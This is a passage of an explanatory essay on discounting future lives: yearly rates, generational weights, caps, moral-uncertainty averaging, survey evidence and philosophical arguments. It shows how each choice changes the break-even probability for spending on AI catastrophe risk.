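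Other objections concern what the model leaves out. Lashkari doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. Jones's model takes AI development as given, though an earlier paper of his covers the trade-off between growth and risk. Lashkari also asks about disasters that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. The VSL can't be used to value these harms, and the multiplier of 3 wouldn't apply to them either.

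Jones has not replied to these criticisms in print. The table of contents of the book containing his chapter, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), lists Chevalier's comment but no response. However, his August slides, from a month after Lashkari's talk, include slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, among the strategies to consider. Both strategies involve more than spending money, so his model can't yet estimate what people would give up by adopting them.

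## How does a yearly rate of time preference translate into a multiplier?

A horizon counts one child in full and ignores another born a day later. Economists usually avoid that cliff by letting the weight of later lives shrink a little every year. The pure rate of time preference sets how fast: it is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. At 1%, a year of life lived a century from now counts for 37% of a year lived today. People have long disagreed about whether any positive rate is defensible, but anyone who picks a rate has also picked a multiplier. (The rates that governments apply to money are a different quantity, because they also allow for future people being richer.)

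### Adding up discounted life-years

Take the steady population again, with N people alive at any time and a lifespan of L years. Call the yearly rate d. A life-year lived t years from now gets the weight e^(−dt), which is compound interest run backwards. With N people alive in every future year, the weights add up to

**all discounted life-years = N / d**

At 1% this is 100 × N, so an endless future counts for as much as a single undiscounted century.

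The people alive today die off steadily. After t years a fraction t/L of them are gone, and after L years all of them are. Weighting the years of those who remain in the same way gives

**discounted life-years of people alive today = N/d × [1 − (1 − e^(−dL)) / (dL)]**

The multiplier is the ratio of the two, and N/d cancels:

**multiplier = 1 / [1 − (1 − e^(−dL)) / (dL)]**

With a lifespan of 80 years and a rate of 1%, dL is 0.8 and the expression in square brackets is 0.312. The multiplier is 1/0.312, or 3.2, and the break-even probability of the $9,000 programme falls from 0.9% to 0.28%.

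| Yearly rate | Multiplier | Break-even | Years of births that give the same multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.7 | 0.035% | 990 |
| 0.5% | 5.7 | 0.16% | 190 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 0.28% | 88 |
| 1.5% | 2.4 | 0.38% | 56 |
| 2% | 2.0 | 0.45% | 40 |
| 3% | 1.6 | 0.56% | 24 |
| 7% | 1.2 | 0.74% | 9 |

The last column converts each rate to a fixed horizon, using the whole-life multiplier of 1 + T/40 for T years of births. A 1% rate gives a multiplier close to the 3 that comes from counting one replacement generation. Jones would have gotten nearly the same result if he had applied his 1% discount to everyone born later instead of adding one generation.

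At low rates the multiplier is roughly 2/(dL) plus two thirds, so halving the rate almost doubles it. At high rates, changing the rate has little effect. Switching from 3% to 7% raises the break-even by less than a fifth of a percentage point, while switching from 1% to 0.1% divides it by eight. For extinction, then, the rates worth debating are those below 1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a model of AI risk and growth, uses a baseline of 3%, at which counting future generations would add only 60% to the value of the living in this calculation.

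The formula discounts from the day of the catastrophe. If the danger comes some years after the spending, every break-even rises by the same proportion, including the one for the living alone, so the multiplier does not change. If the programme spends evenly over a decade and the danger arrives at the end, the average gap is five years, and the break-evens rise by 5% at a 1% rate, 16% at 3% and 42% at 7%. At 7%, the break-even goes from 0.74% to about 1.05%, so the delay raises it by more than counting future people lowers it.

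### Where the far future goes

At a rate of 1%, half of the total weight given to the future falls in the first 69 years and 99% in the first 460. At 0.1%, the same shares take 690 and 4,600 years. At either rate, the total weight is almost the same whether humanity would otherwise last ten thousand years or a billion.

The multiplier of 12,500 from the first section assumed only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, which gives an expected future of a million years. If we count by heads, an endless future gives the same multiplier at a rate of about 0.0001% a year, and hardly anyone would propose a rate that small. Even a 0.1% rate removes more than 99% of the multiplier.

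Many economists find this uncomfortable too. Martin Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) points out that a constant rate makes a cataclysm four centuries from now much less important than one three centuries from now. At 1% a year it matters 37% as much, and at 3% only 5% as much. Weitzman thought almost nobody feels this way, since both dates just seem very far off. This suggests that a constant rate poorly describes how people feel about the distant future, though it doesn't tell us which weights would be right.

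### Extinction risk and falling numbers work like a rate

Even a person with no time preference may need a positive discount rate, because later people might never exist. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates the yearly chance that an individual dies from the yearly chance that everyone does. A selfish person discounts at the sum of the two, because either event ends her consumption. For a family line of constant size, births make up for individual deaths, so only the chance of extinction remains in the rate.

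A 17% risk per century is about 0.19% a year. At that rate, the formula gives a multiplier of 14, close to the 13 estimated earlier from Ord's figures.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise the risk of extinction become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. In the break-even formula, this holds for background risk that the programme does not reduce. Raising that risk from 0.1% to 1% a year cuts the multiplier from 25.7 to 3.2. But risk that the programme can reduce belongs in p, the chance of catastrophe, where a higher value makes the programme more worthwhile. Including the same risk in both the multiplier and p would count it twice.

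*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also allows a yearly rate to represent how little we know about the moral value of the distant future. On that paper's assumptions, one imagined future is worth about 19,000 years of the present population's welfare at a rate of 0.05%, but only 95 years at 1.4%. However, not knowing what the year 3000 will be like gives no particular reason to discount it at 0.05% rather than 1.4%.

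Growiec and Prettner's model also adjusts the rate for population change, subtracting growth and adding decline. If the world population shrank by 0.5% a year for ever, roughly the pace of the UN's low-birth scenario after 2053, the multiplier at a 1% rate would fall from 3.2 to about 2.1. At a 0.1% rate it would fall from 25.7 to about 4.3, and the break-even would rise from 0.035% to 0.21%. So fertility matters a great deal at a very low rate, though it hardly mattered with a cut-off at a century. But a thousand years of decline at 0.5% a year would leave about 55 million people, and no demographer can say whether that is likely.

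### Does the rate apply inside a lifetime?

The formula discounts every year of life by its date, including the later years of people alive today. At 1%, their 40 remaining years count as 31. The programme's value per living person stays at $10 million, so each discounted year is worth about $321,000 instead of $250,000. The health department does the same when it divides its VSL by 23.1 discounted years.

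Alternatively, one can keep the $10 million for each living person, value each birth at a full life, which is worth twice as much, and discount that life only from the date of birth. The steady population has N/80 births a year, and discounting them adds up to N/(80d) births. This gives

**multiplier = 1 + 2/(dL)**

or 3.5 at a 1% rate. Here a rate d has exactly the same effect as a horizon of 1/d years of births, so 1% matches a century and 0.1% matches a thousand years.

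| Yearly rate | Every year of life discounted | Only the date of birth discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.7 (0.035%) | 26.0 (0.035%) |
| 1% | 3.2 (0.28%) | 3.5 (0.26%) |
| 3% | 1.6 (0.56%) | 1.8 (0.49%) |
| 7% | 1.2 (0.74%) | 1.4 (0.66%) |

The two ways of discounting differ only in how much a newborn counts. Discounting every year takes a larger share off a newborn's long life than off the shorter time the average living person has left. A newborn's life is therefore worth 1.46 times the average living person's at a 3% rate, and 1.21 times at 7%. Discounting by date of birth keeps the ratio at 2 at any rate.

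The right convention depends on what the rate is for. Someone who thinks welfare matters less the later it comes should also discount the later years of people already alive. If the rate instead expresses weaker ties to later generations, discounting should depend on date of birth, and a person's own old age shouldn't count for less. A weakness of discounting from birth is that it assumes value rises in proportion to undiscounted years. If each birth is instead worth the same $10 million as a living person, the multiplier at 1% is 2.25, as it was for a century of births.

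The standard economic literature does not settle this choice. In *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?*, Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014) use the average consumption of people alive at each date and set aside models that treat years within a life differently from generations. The choice changes the break-even by less than a tenth of a percentage point at every rate in the table.

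### When the rate itself is uncertain

Suppose someone thinks 0.1% and 1.5% are equally likely to be the right rate. The multipliers are 25.7 and 2.4, and their average is 14, which puts the break-even at 0.064%. More than nine tenths of that average comes from the 0.1% rate. Averaging the rates instead would give a rate of 0.8%, a multiplier of 3.8 and a break-even of 0.24%.

Weitzman argued against averaging the rates. He was writing about climate change and similar problems, where the uncertain quantity is a future interest rate, and he listed pure time preference among the many things that rate depends on. What a planner should average, he wrote, is "not discount rates at various times, but discount factors", meaning the weights that the rates produce. In the example, the weights on a life-year go like this:

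| Years from now | Weight at 0.1% | Weight at 1.5% | Average weight | Single rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.861 | 0.925 | 0.78% |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.223 | 0.564 | 0.57% |
| 500 | 0.607 | 0.0006 | 0.304 | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.0000003 | 0.184 | 0.17% |

After a few centuries the 1.5% case adds almost nothing to the multiplier, which is then about half what it would be at 0.1% alone. That single halving reduces the multiplier far less than centuries of compounding at the higher rate would. Weitzman proved that the effective rate always falls towards the lowest rate that has any chance of being right. His proof requires only that no rate is negative, so the lowest can be zero.

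The further apart the candidate rates are, the further the effective rate falls below their average. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, compare two pairs of rates that each average 4%. Over 400 years, the effective rate is 3.2% for the pair 3% and 5%, and 1.2% for the pair 1% and 7%.

The argument is awkward for anyone who adopted a rate to limit how much the far future counts. A rate of 0.001% gives a multiplier of about 2,500. Someone who assigns that rate just a 1% chance of being right adds 25 to her average multiplier, nearly as much as if she were certain of 0.1%. In a later paper on climate change, Weitzman noted the same danger, that if there is even a tiny probability that pure time preference is near zero, the expected loss can become very large. A break-even obtained by averaging therefore depends heavily on how much confidence she places in the lowest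 rate she is willing to consider.

### Putting two moral views on one scale

*Harnessing uncertainty*, a web tutorial from Shaping Tomorrow's World, applies Weitzman's method to uncertainty about whether the rate of pure time preference is zero or positive. The method may not carry over from interest rates, because we will eventually observe what an interest rate turns out to be, but nobody will ever observe the correct rate of pure time preference, if there is one.

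Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, asked 2,160 economists which discount rate to use for climate projects. When he averaged their answers, their disagreement alone made the effective rate fall steeply over time. Freeman and Groom reply that this result depends on what the economists disagreed about. If they were forecasting interest rates, more forecasts should narrow the uncertainty, and the effective rate hardly falls. If they were stating ethical views, a larger survey measures the disagreement more precisely but doesn't narrow it. A steep fall can then be justified, but combining the views is a social choice problem with no uncontroversial solution.

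In the running example the difficulty shows up as a choice of units. The average of 14 assumes that a living person's remaining life is worth the same $10 million whichever rate is right. This is natural but not forced, and other common scales give other answers:

| What is worth the same at both rates | Multiplier | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| A year of life lived today | 16 | 0.056% |
| The remaining life of a person alive today | 14 | 0.064% |
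| The whole of humanity's future | 4.4 | 0.21% |
| A year of life lived 500 years from now | 2.4 | 0.37% |

When a year of life 500 years from now is the fixed unit, the high discount rate dominates the average. Someone who discounts at 1.5% a year values a year of life today about 1,800 times as much as one 500 years away, so in that unit their view puts an enormous value on the present. The economist Christian Gollier made the same point about money in 2004, showing that averaging an investment's future value instead of its present value pushes the effective rate up towards the highest possible figure. After a long debate, most of the economists involved accepted something like Weitzman's conclusion, though for different reasons.

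*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) considers a government that doesn't know how to weigh future lives against present ones. It defends averaging across moral views, but only where they measure value on a comparable scale. Present lives seem the best candidate for that scale here, because people who disagree about time preference can still agree on what a life is worth today, and people alive today pay for the programme. That favours a multiplier of 14 to 16. But someone who firmly believes in a 1.5% rate could fairly complain that her view has less than a tenth of the influence even though it has half the credence.

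Some economists would refuse to average, but for a yes-or-no decision with two possible rates, the minimax-regret rule gives the same answer as averaging. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) argues against settling on any single rate. The approach named in its title is to choose the policy whose worst shortfall, compared with the best choice in hindsight, is smallest. If the programme is funded and the right rate is 1.5%, the shortfall is the cost minus the benefit at 1.5%. If it is refused and the right rate is 0.1%, the shortfall is the benefit at 0.1% minus the cost. The two shortfalls are equal when the average benefit equals the cost, which again happens at 0.064%. Comparing them requires the same common scale as averaging.

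Voting needs no common scale, because voters only have to say which rate they prefer. Freeman and Groom note that majority voting would select the median rate. But if a committee of 101 members were split between 0.1% and 1.5%, the break-even would be either 0.035% or 0.38%, and one member changing sides could move it from one to the other.

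## What if each future person simply counts for less?

A yearly discount rate makes a person's weight depend on when they live. Many people hold a looser view, that future people matter but less than people alive today. There are several ways to formalize this view, and they give very different break-even probabilities when the number of future people is large.

Let F be the value of all future lives at full weight, as a multiple of the value at stake for the living. One replacement generation gives F = 2, because F counts years of life and each newborn therefore counts double. The 0.1% chance of a billion more years gives an F of about 25,000, twice the first section's 12,500, which counted heads. At full weight the multiplier is 1 + F, and each method below reduces F differently.

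### The same reduced weight for everyone

The simplest method gives every future person the same weight w, whenever they are born:

**multiplier = 1 + w × F**

A flat weight on future people doesn't keep the multiplier small if the future is huge. A weight of 10% on one replacement generation gives a multiplier of 1.2 and a break-even of 0.75%. But if the future is worth a million times the present stake, even a weight of 0.1% gives a multiplier of about 1,000 and a break-even of 0.0009%, or 1 in 110,000.

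Keeping the multiplier at 3 in that case would require a weight of 1 in 500,000. If astronomers found that the Earth would stay habitable ten times longer, the weight would have to fall to 1 in 5 million. It is hard to see why a person born in 2200 should matter ten times less because of a discovery about the distant future. Someone who adjusts the weight like this has chosen the multiplier first and worked out the weight from it.

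Flat weights work better alongside a cut-off. If everyone born in the next century gets half weight, and we count whole lives, the total is 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.25 and the break-even is 0.40%.

### A weight that shrinks with each generation

Suppose instead that each replacement generation counts for a fraction b of the one before it. The next generation adds 2b to the multiplier, the one after adds 2b², and so on. If this continues without end, the terms add up to

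**multiplier = 1 + 2b / (1 − b)**

With b = 0.5, the multiplier is 3 and the break-even is 0.30%. With b = 0.9, they are 19 and 0.047%, and with b = 0.99, they are 199 and 0.0045%. When b = 0.5, the first three future generations get seven eighths of the weight given to the future, so the length of humanity's future hardly matters, as with a yearly rate.

Cutting the weight by a fixed fraction each generation is close to discounting at a yearly rate. Halving it every 80 years is the same as discounting at 0.87% a year, and b = 0.9 matches 0.13%. With halving, the yearly version gives a multiplier of 3.9 instead of 3, because it reduces the weight gradually, while the generational version applies the whole first cut to a baby born tomorrow. The multiplier would rise to 5 if the next generation got full weight and the cuts started with the one after.

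Generations also overlap. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, points out that many children alive now will still be alive in 2100, alongside people who can expect to live well into the 22nd century. No date therefore separates present people from future people. A generational weight still needs a cutoff date, so, like a fixed horizon, it treats people born on either side of that date very differently. The yearly version avoids this problem.

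### A cap on the total

Someone could also decide that the whole future, however large, counts for at most some fixed multiple of the present stake. A cap of 2 gives a multiplier of 3, and a cap of 10 gives a multiplier of 11. This approach has the advantage of making it clear that the multiplier is a direct choice.

| | F = 2 (one replacement generation) | F = 25,000 | F = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
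| Flat weight of 0.1% | 1.002 (0.9%) | 26 (0.035%) | 1,001 (0.0009%) |
| Flat weight of 10% | 1.2 (0.75%) | 2,501 (0.0004%) | 100,001 (0.000009%) |
| Weight halves each generation | 2 (0.45%) | 3 (0.30%) | 3 (0.30%) |
| Weight falls by a tenth each generation | 2.8 (0.32%) | 19 (0.047%) | 19 (0.047%) |
| Future capped at 10 times the present | 3 (0.30%) | 11 (0.082%) | 11 (0.082%) |

When the size of the future is uncertain, using a cap also requires deciding whether it applies to the expected total or to each possible future separately. Suppose the cap is 100, and there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years and otherwise it ends soon anyway. Capping the expected total gives a multiplier of 101 and a break-even of 0.009%. Capping each possible future separately adds only 0.1% × 100 = 0.1, so the multiplier is 1.1 and the break-even is 0.82%, about 90 times higher.

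The drawback of any cap is that people beyond it count for nothing. With a cap of 10, five replacement generations reach the limit, so a future of 400 million years is worth no more than one of 400 years.

### Being unsure which view is right

A reduced weight can also come from doubt. Take someone who is 90% confident that only present people count and 10% confident that everyone counts equally. The most influential proposal for such cases is the averaging across moral views from the last section, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness. The average here is

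**0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 + F) = 1 + 0.1 × F**

This is equivalent to a flat weight of 10% and has the same weakness. Someone only 0.1% confident in the equal-weight view still gets a multiplier of about 1,000 if F is a million. Philosophers call this fanaticism, meaning that a theory someone thinks is very unlikely to be true controls their decision because so much is at stake if it is true. For this reason, *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) rejects expected choiceworthiness as a foundation and looks for non-fanatical rules in the theory of how to combine different people's welfare.

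As with yearly rates, the result also depends on how the two views are put on a common scale. The average above assumes that a present life is worth the same on both views. If instead the whole of humanity's present and future is worth the same on both, 10% confidence in equal weight can't raise the multiplier above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, however large F is.

Other methods don't need a common scale. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, though he called this a metaphor and not exactly correct. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) develop the idea using bargaining theory in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. One of the theory's standard tools, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each raised to the power of that side's share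 of the delegates.

Suppose the delegates must divide the $9,000 a head, and the risk is below 0.9%. The equal-weight delegates want all of it spent on AI safety, and the present-only delegates want it spent on hospitals. If each side's gain is proportional to the money it gets, and neither gets anything without a deal, the solution gives each side a share of the money equal to its share of seats. If the equal-weight delegates hold 10% of the seats, AI safety gets $900 a head. F doesn't affect the split, because multiplying one side's gains by a million raises the score of every possible deal by the same factor, so the best deal stays the same.

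If the money can't be divided, the outcome depends on the voting rule. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) favours a rule under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so the programme would have a 10% chance of going ahead. Under majority voting it would fail. If parliament has many decisions to make, however, the equal-weight delegates can give way on matters they think minor in return for support on extinction. The size of the future then matters again, but only relative to the importance of everything else under the same theory.

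None of these bargaining rules gives a break-even probability in the ordinary sense, because the programme gets the same $900, or the same one chance in ten, whether the risk is 0.5% or 0.05%. If the risk is above 0.9%, both groups of delegates want the programme.

### What present people would pay

Each of those methods needs a number, whether w, b, a cap or a degree of confidence. The ethical arguments for a reduced weight, covered in the next section, rarely produce one. One alternative is to ask how much people alive today care about future people, and cost-benefit analysis already has a way to do that.

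Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argue that people lose welfare when something they are morally committed to is harmed, and that agencies should measure the loss by what those people would pay to prevent it. (Eric Posner is not the judge who put a dollar value on extinction.) Their examples include protecting foreigners, animals and future generations. They concede that preventing such losses is not the main reason to protect moral values, but they think the losses could be very large and that an agency that ignores them might be acting unlawfully.

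Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges based on altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what people would pay to benefit future generations. If 330 million Americans would each pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges. As precedents, they cite a Justice Department analysis that counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do, and a federal appeals court decision that rejected a damage estimate that left out the value people place on wilderness they will never visit.

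EPA guidance gives a reason to leave out what people would pay to benefit others. If I care about my neighbours, I care about their tax bills as well as their safety, and counting only the safety would make everyone pay too much. Shulman and Thornley reply that this doesn't apply to future generations, who won't be paying for what we fund now. Their reply holds for costs that today's taxpayers bear in full, but it would be weaker for a programme funded by long-term government debt.

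The $5 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. Adding $5 a year makes almost no difference to the running example. Over ten years it comes to $50, so the programme's safety benefits to living people would have to be worth $8,950 per person instead of $9,000, and the break-even would fall from 0.9% to 0.895%. Halving the break-even would require $450 a year per American.

We can also work backwards from a multiplier to how much people would have to pay for the sake of future generations. Jones's multiplier of 3 makes the programme worthwhile at a risk of 0.3%. At that risk, people would pay $3,000 each over the decade for their own safety, so they would have to pay another $6,000, or $600 a year, for the sake of the unborn. Someone can defend a multiplier of 3 on moral grounds without claiming that people would pay that much, but anyone who defends it as a summary of what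 the public wants should expect to find such payments. An agency that counts these payments for the unborn must drop the multiplier, or it would count future people twice.

### What people say in surveys

Researchers have asked the public to trade present lives against future ones for more than thirty years. In the best-known study, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, interviewers telephoned about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. They described two pollution programmes with the same cost, one saving 100 lives now and the other saving, say, 200 lives in 25 years, and asked which the government should choose. A follow-up question changed the number of future lives or the date, to narrow down where each person would switch. The median answers were:

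| Years ahead | Lives saved then that equal one life saved now | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | about 45 | 3.8% |

If we use these trade-offs as weights on future births, and let the weights keep falling after year 100 as they do between years 50 and 100, all future births together count for as much as about 15 years of births at full weight. That gives a multiplier of roughly 1.4 and a break-even of 0.65%.

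Answers varied widely around the median. At 100 years, 47% of respondents preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 later. Yet at every horizon about a tenth chose the future programme even when it saved fewer lives than the present one. Those people give a later life at least as much weight as a life today, so the average weight on a life in 100 years must be at least about 10%, several times the median of 2%. A planner who used the average would therefore count future lives much more than one who used the median, and at long horizons the average would depend mostly on the tenth who favour the future.

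The reasons people gave are a bigger problem for using these answers as weights. Of the Washington-area respondents who always chose the present, 31% said that better technology would make it easier to save people later, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. Neither reason is about how much a later life matters. The technology argument also doesn't apply to extinction, since nobody would be left to use it. Cropper and colleagues acknowledge that short telephone interviews are an imperfect way to study such hard choices, and that the order of the questions slightly affected the answers.

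Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, tested the effect of wording by giving 401 respondents different versions of the question. The apparent preference for present lives varied widely between versions, and in many it vanished. One version asked people to choose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 lives in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. According to Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, 80% chose the even split. Anyone who cared only about the number of lives saved, but gave later lives even slightly less weight, would have chosen the 300.

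Graham and colleagues built on that question in face-to-face interviews with a representative British sample. Respondents chose among three health policies. The first would save 3 million lives in their own generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's. The second would save none in their own generation and 3 million in each of the other two, and the third would save 2 million in each of the three. Only 13% chose the first policy. The researchers suspected that people liked equal shares, so they replaced the third policy with one that would save 1, 2 and 3 million lives, in that order. The share choosing the first policy then rose to 23%.

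Every policy saved 6 million lives, so anyone who had a b below 1 and cared only about the weighted total would have preferred the policy favouring their own generation. On that reading, at least 70% of the British respondents put b at 1 or above, while the median American in the telephone surveys treated one life now as worth 45 lives a century from now. The British question shows only the direction of people's preferences, because no one had to give up lives overall to help a later generation. Many members of "your children's generation" are also already alive, so the answers are little evidence of how people value the unborn.

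People may also discount the future because they doubt that help will reach it. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran six online studies with 5,095 Americans. In the first, participants chose between saving one person today for certain and saving ten people 100 to 100,000 years from now, with the chance of success varying from 0% to 100%. The further in the future the ten people were, the more certainty participants wanted before choosing them. Someone who counted every life equally would switch to saving the ten at 10%. Someone who switched at 75% would be valuing 7.5 expected future lives the same as one present life, which gives each future life a weight of about 13%. The task can't measure weights below 10%, because a person with a lower weight wouldn't switch even at 100%.

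Experiments in the later studies suggest that doubt about success reduces concern for future people more than low concern increases doubt. The break-even formula already accounts for doubt about whether a programme works, through the share of risk removed, and for doubt about how long humanity will last, through F. Using a survey weight that includes the same doubts would count them twice and set the break-even too high.

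People answering hypothetical questions also give up nothing. Freitas-Groff and Makkar (2024), in *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity*, registered an experiment in which participants decide how many real meals for homeless people and how much clean water to donate now or in twenty years. Twenty years is short for this purpose, but choices with real consequences would be a useful check on the telephone answers.

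All of these studies ask about saving people who will be alive anyway, while extinction would prevent people from existing. One survey that Shulman and Thornley cite comes closer, by asking whether human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that a few people survive. At first, 23% said yes. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today. A government that wanted to base its multiplier on public opinion would first have to decide which of those prompts to include.

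## Is there a good reason to count later people for less?

A government can learn from surveys how much weight its citizens give to later people, but not whether that weight is right. Most moral philosophers who have written about the question think that a person's date of birth is not in itself a reason to count them for less. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that when someone lives can't change how much their happiness matters from an impartial point of view. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician whose 1928 paper on saving started the modern theory, called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed it on a weak imagination. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* (𝛿 is economists' symbol for the pure rate of time preference), points out that John Rawls, utilitarianism's best-known critic, agreed with Sidgwick and Ramsey.

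Ramsey felt differently in private. Three years before the paper, he told a Cambridge discussion society that he saw the world in perspective, in time as well as in space, and that the eventual death of everything had a present value of almost nothing. This is compatible with the paper if the paper concerns how a planner should weigh generations and the talk concerns what Ramsey himself happened to care about. The hard question is whether a government may discount the future as he did in private.

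### Distance in time and distance in space

Derek Parfit's *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981) argued in more detail that the standard practice of discounting is unjustified, and in later work he compared time with space. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger can't excuse himself by saying the stranger was far away. If he leaves broken glass in the wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, the delay doesn't excuse him either. A constant discount rate of 5% a year also implies that one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

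Tyler Cowen and Parfit's 1992 essay *Against the Social Discount Rate* finds that most of the usual reasons for discounting concern something other than time. For example, predictions about the far future are more often wrong, which is a reason to multiply an outcome by its probability but doesn't make the outcome less bad if it happens. For extinction, the 0.19% yearly rate based on Ord's figures already makes this adjustment for probability.

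In *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons* (2013), Minz Woo defends a positive discount rate against Parfit, arguing that future societies may be radically different from ours. But such societies could be much better or much worse to live in, so the argument lowers the multiplier only for someone who expects later lives to be worse on average.

Economic growth is a good reason to discount money, because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. That doesn't mean a rich person's life is worth less, and if later people live better, extinction destroys more. The argument from opportunity cost is also about money. A dollar invested today will be worth more in a century, so compensating later people for some kinds of damage may be cheaper than preventing it, but human extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

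Some economists would instead defer to the impatience that people show in their own lives. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) defends this within a single life. If satisfying people's preferences is what matters, a preference for having good things sooner counts, even if it is irrational. But this reasoning doesn't apply between generations, because they are different people. On this argument, we should discount the later years of each life but not count people for less because they are born later. At 3%, that cuts a newborn's weight from 2 average living people to 1.46, so one replacement generation gives a multiplier of 2.46 and a break-even of 0.37%, compared with 0.30% without the discount. This discount doesn't limit the number of generations that count.

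### Does impartiality ask too much of the living?

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it reasonable to treat all generations alike but could not accept the consequences. Savings earn a return that benefits everyone who comes later. Arrow estimated that if those people count in full and the generations never end, people today should save two thirds or more of their income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

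The figure comes from a simple model. If capital earns a return r and people save a share s of their income, consumption grows by s × r a year. According to the Ramsey rule, saving is at its best level when the return equals the pure rate of time preference, δ, plus the growth rate times η, a number for how fast extra consumption loses value. Combining the two gives

**share of income to save = (r − δ) / (η × r)**

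With no time preference, the return cancels and the share is 1/η, which is two thirds when η is 1.5.

A small rate of time preference only slightly reduces the excessive saving. With a 5% return, a rate of 0.5% lowers the share of income saved from 67% to 60%. Lowering it to 25% requires a rate of about 3.1%. At that rate, all of humanity's future adds only about 60% to the value of the living. But raising η to 4 also gives 25%, with no time preference at all. Mogensen mentions this solution and another that relies on technical progress, citing a survey of the debate by Greaves. So the excessive saving is as much a reason to doubt the model's other assumptions as to discount later people.

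Parfit's more direct reply seems right. If no generation is obliged to give up more than a certain amount, we should limit the sacrifice itself. Discounting gives later people less weight even when helping them requires very little sacrifice.

The $9,000 programme costs 1% of GDP, well below any plausible limit on sacrifice, so Arrow's argument is no reason to lower its multiplier. The argument matters more for the total budget. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, expects humanity to last another million years and counts everyone in full would value the programme at about $250 million per person. They would value almost any further programme with a similar effect at about as much, so only the limit on sacrifice would stop the spending.

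### The trouble with an endless future

Treating all generations equally creates a mathematical difficulty if humanity never dies out. The total welfare of any decent future is then infinite, and so is the total of a future twice as good, so we can't compare them by adding up welfare. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans showed that any numerical ranking of endless futures that meets a few mild-looking conditions has to favour earlier welfare to some degree. One condition is that a small change in what people consume should make only a small difference to the ranking.

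There is a related problem with dividing a fixed stock of a resource among all future generations. Suppose the stock is one unit and each generation's welfare is the square root of its share. Total welfare is then 10 if the stock is split among 100 generations and 100 if it is split among 10,000. Spreading the stock more thinly always raises the total, so no plan is best, and in the limit every generation gets nothing.

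Any positive rate of time preference makes the total finite, and at 0.0001% a year the multiplier is still about 25,000. A small yearly chance of extinction also makes the expected total finite, without any time preference. But the expected total is infinite again for anyone who thinks there is some chance, however small, that humanity will last forever, because that chance times infinity is infinite. Infinite totals are a serious problem for anyone adding up the value of the far future, but they give no reason to choose a rate of 1% over 0.0001%.

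### Special ties to nearer descendants

Distance in space does affect how people treat one another, at least when it goes with weaker relationships. Parents put their own children first, and most of us think they may. Mogensen bases his defence of time preference on this partiality. He writes that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. In the same way, we could care more about our children's generation than about people born in 2500 without thinking that being born later makes anyone matter less. As the generations pass, our descendants become more distant relations, whether or not the kinship is biological, and the extra concern we may have for them shrinks.

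Parfit had two objections to appealing to special ties to justify a standard discount rate, and Broome repeated them with approval in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*. One was that special ties make no difference when the issue is whether to inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, because many people who think it permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one would feel very differently if the one were their own child.

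Parfit's other, stronger objection is that kinship adds to what we owe everybody, so a descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. A constant discount rate eventually breaks this rule. At 1.5% a year, a person living 500 years from now counts for 1/1,710 as much as one of us. Anyone who accepts both that weight and the rule has to value one of us above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He thinks it plausible that the weight should never fall below 1/500. At 1% a year, it would do so after about 620 years.

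The argument therefore supports a weight that drops over the first few generations and then levels off. Economists usually avoid a discount rate that falls with time, because later generations may not carry out the plans that earlier ones made. People today may want their great-grandchildren to save for the generation after, but those great-grandchildren may weigh their own interests against their children's differently than we do. Mogensen replies that this inconsistency is a fault in one person but not in a society, whose members are different people with different loyalties.

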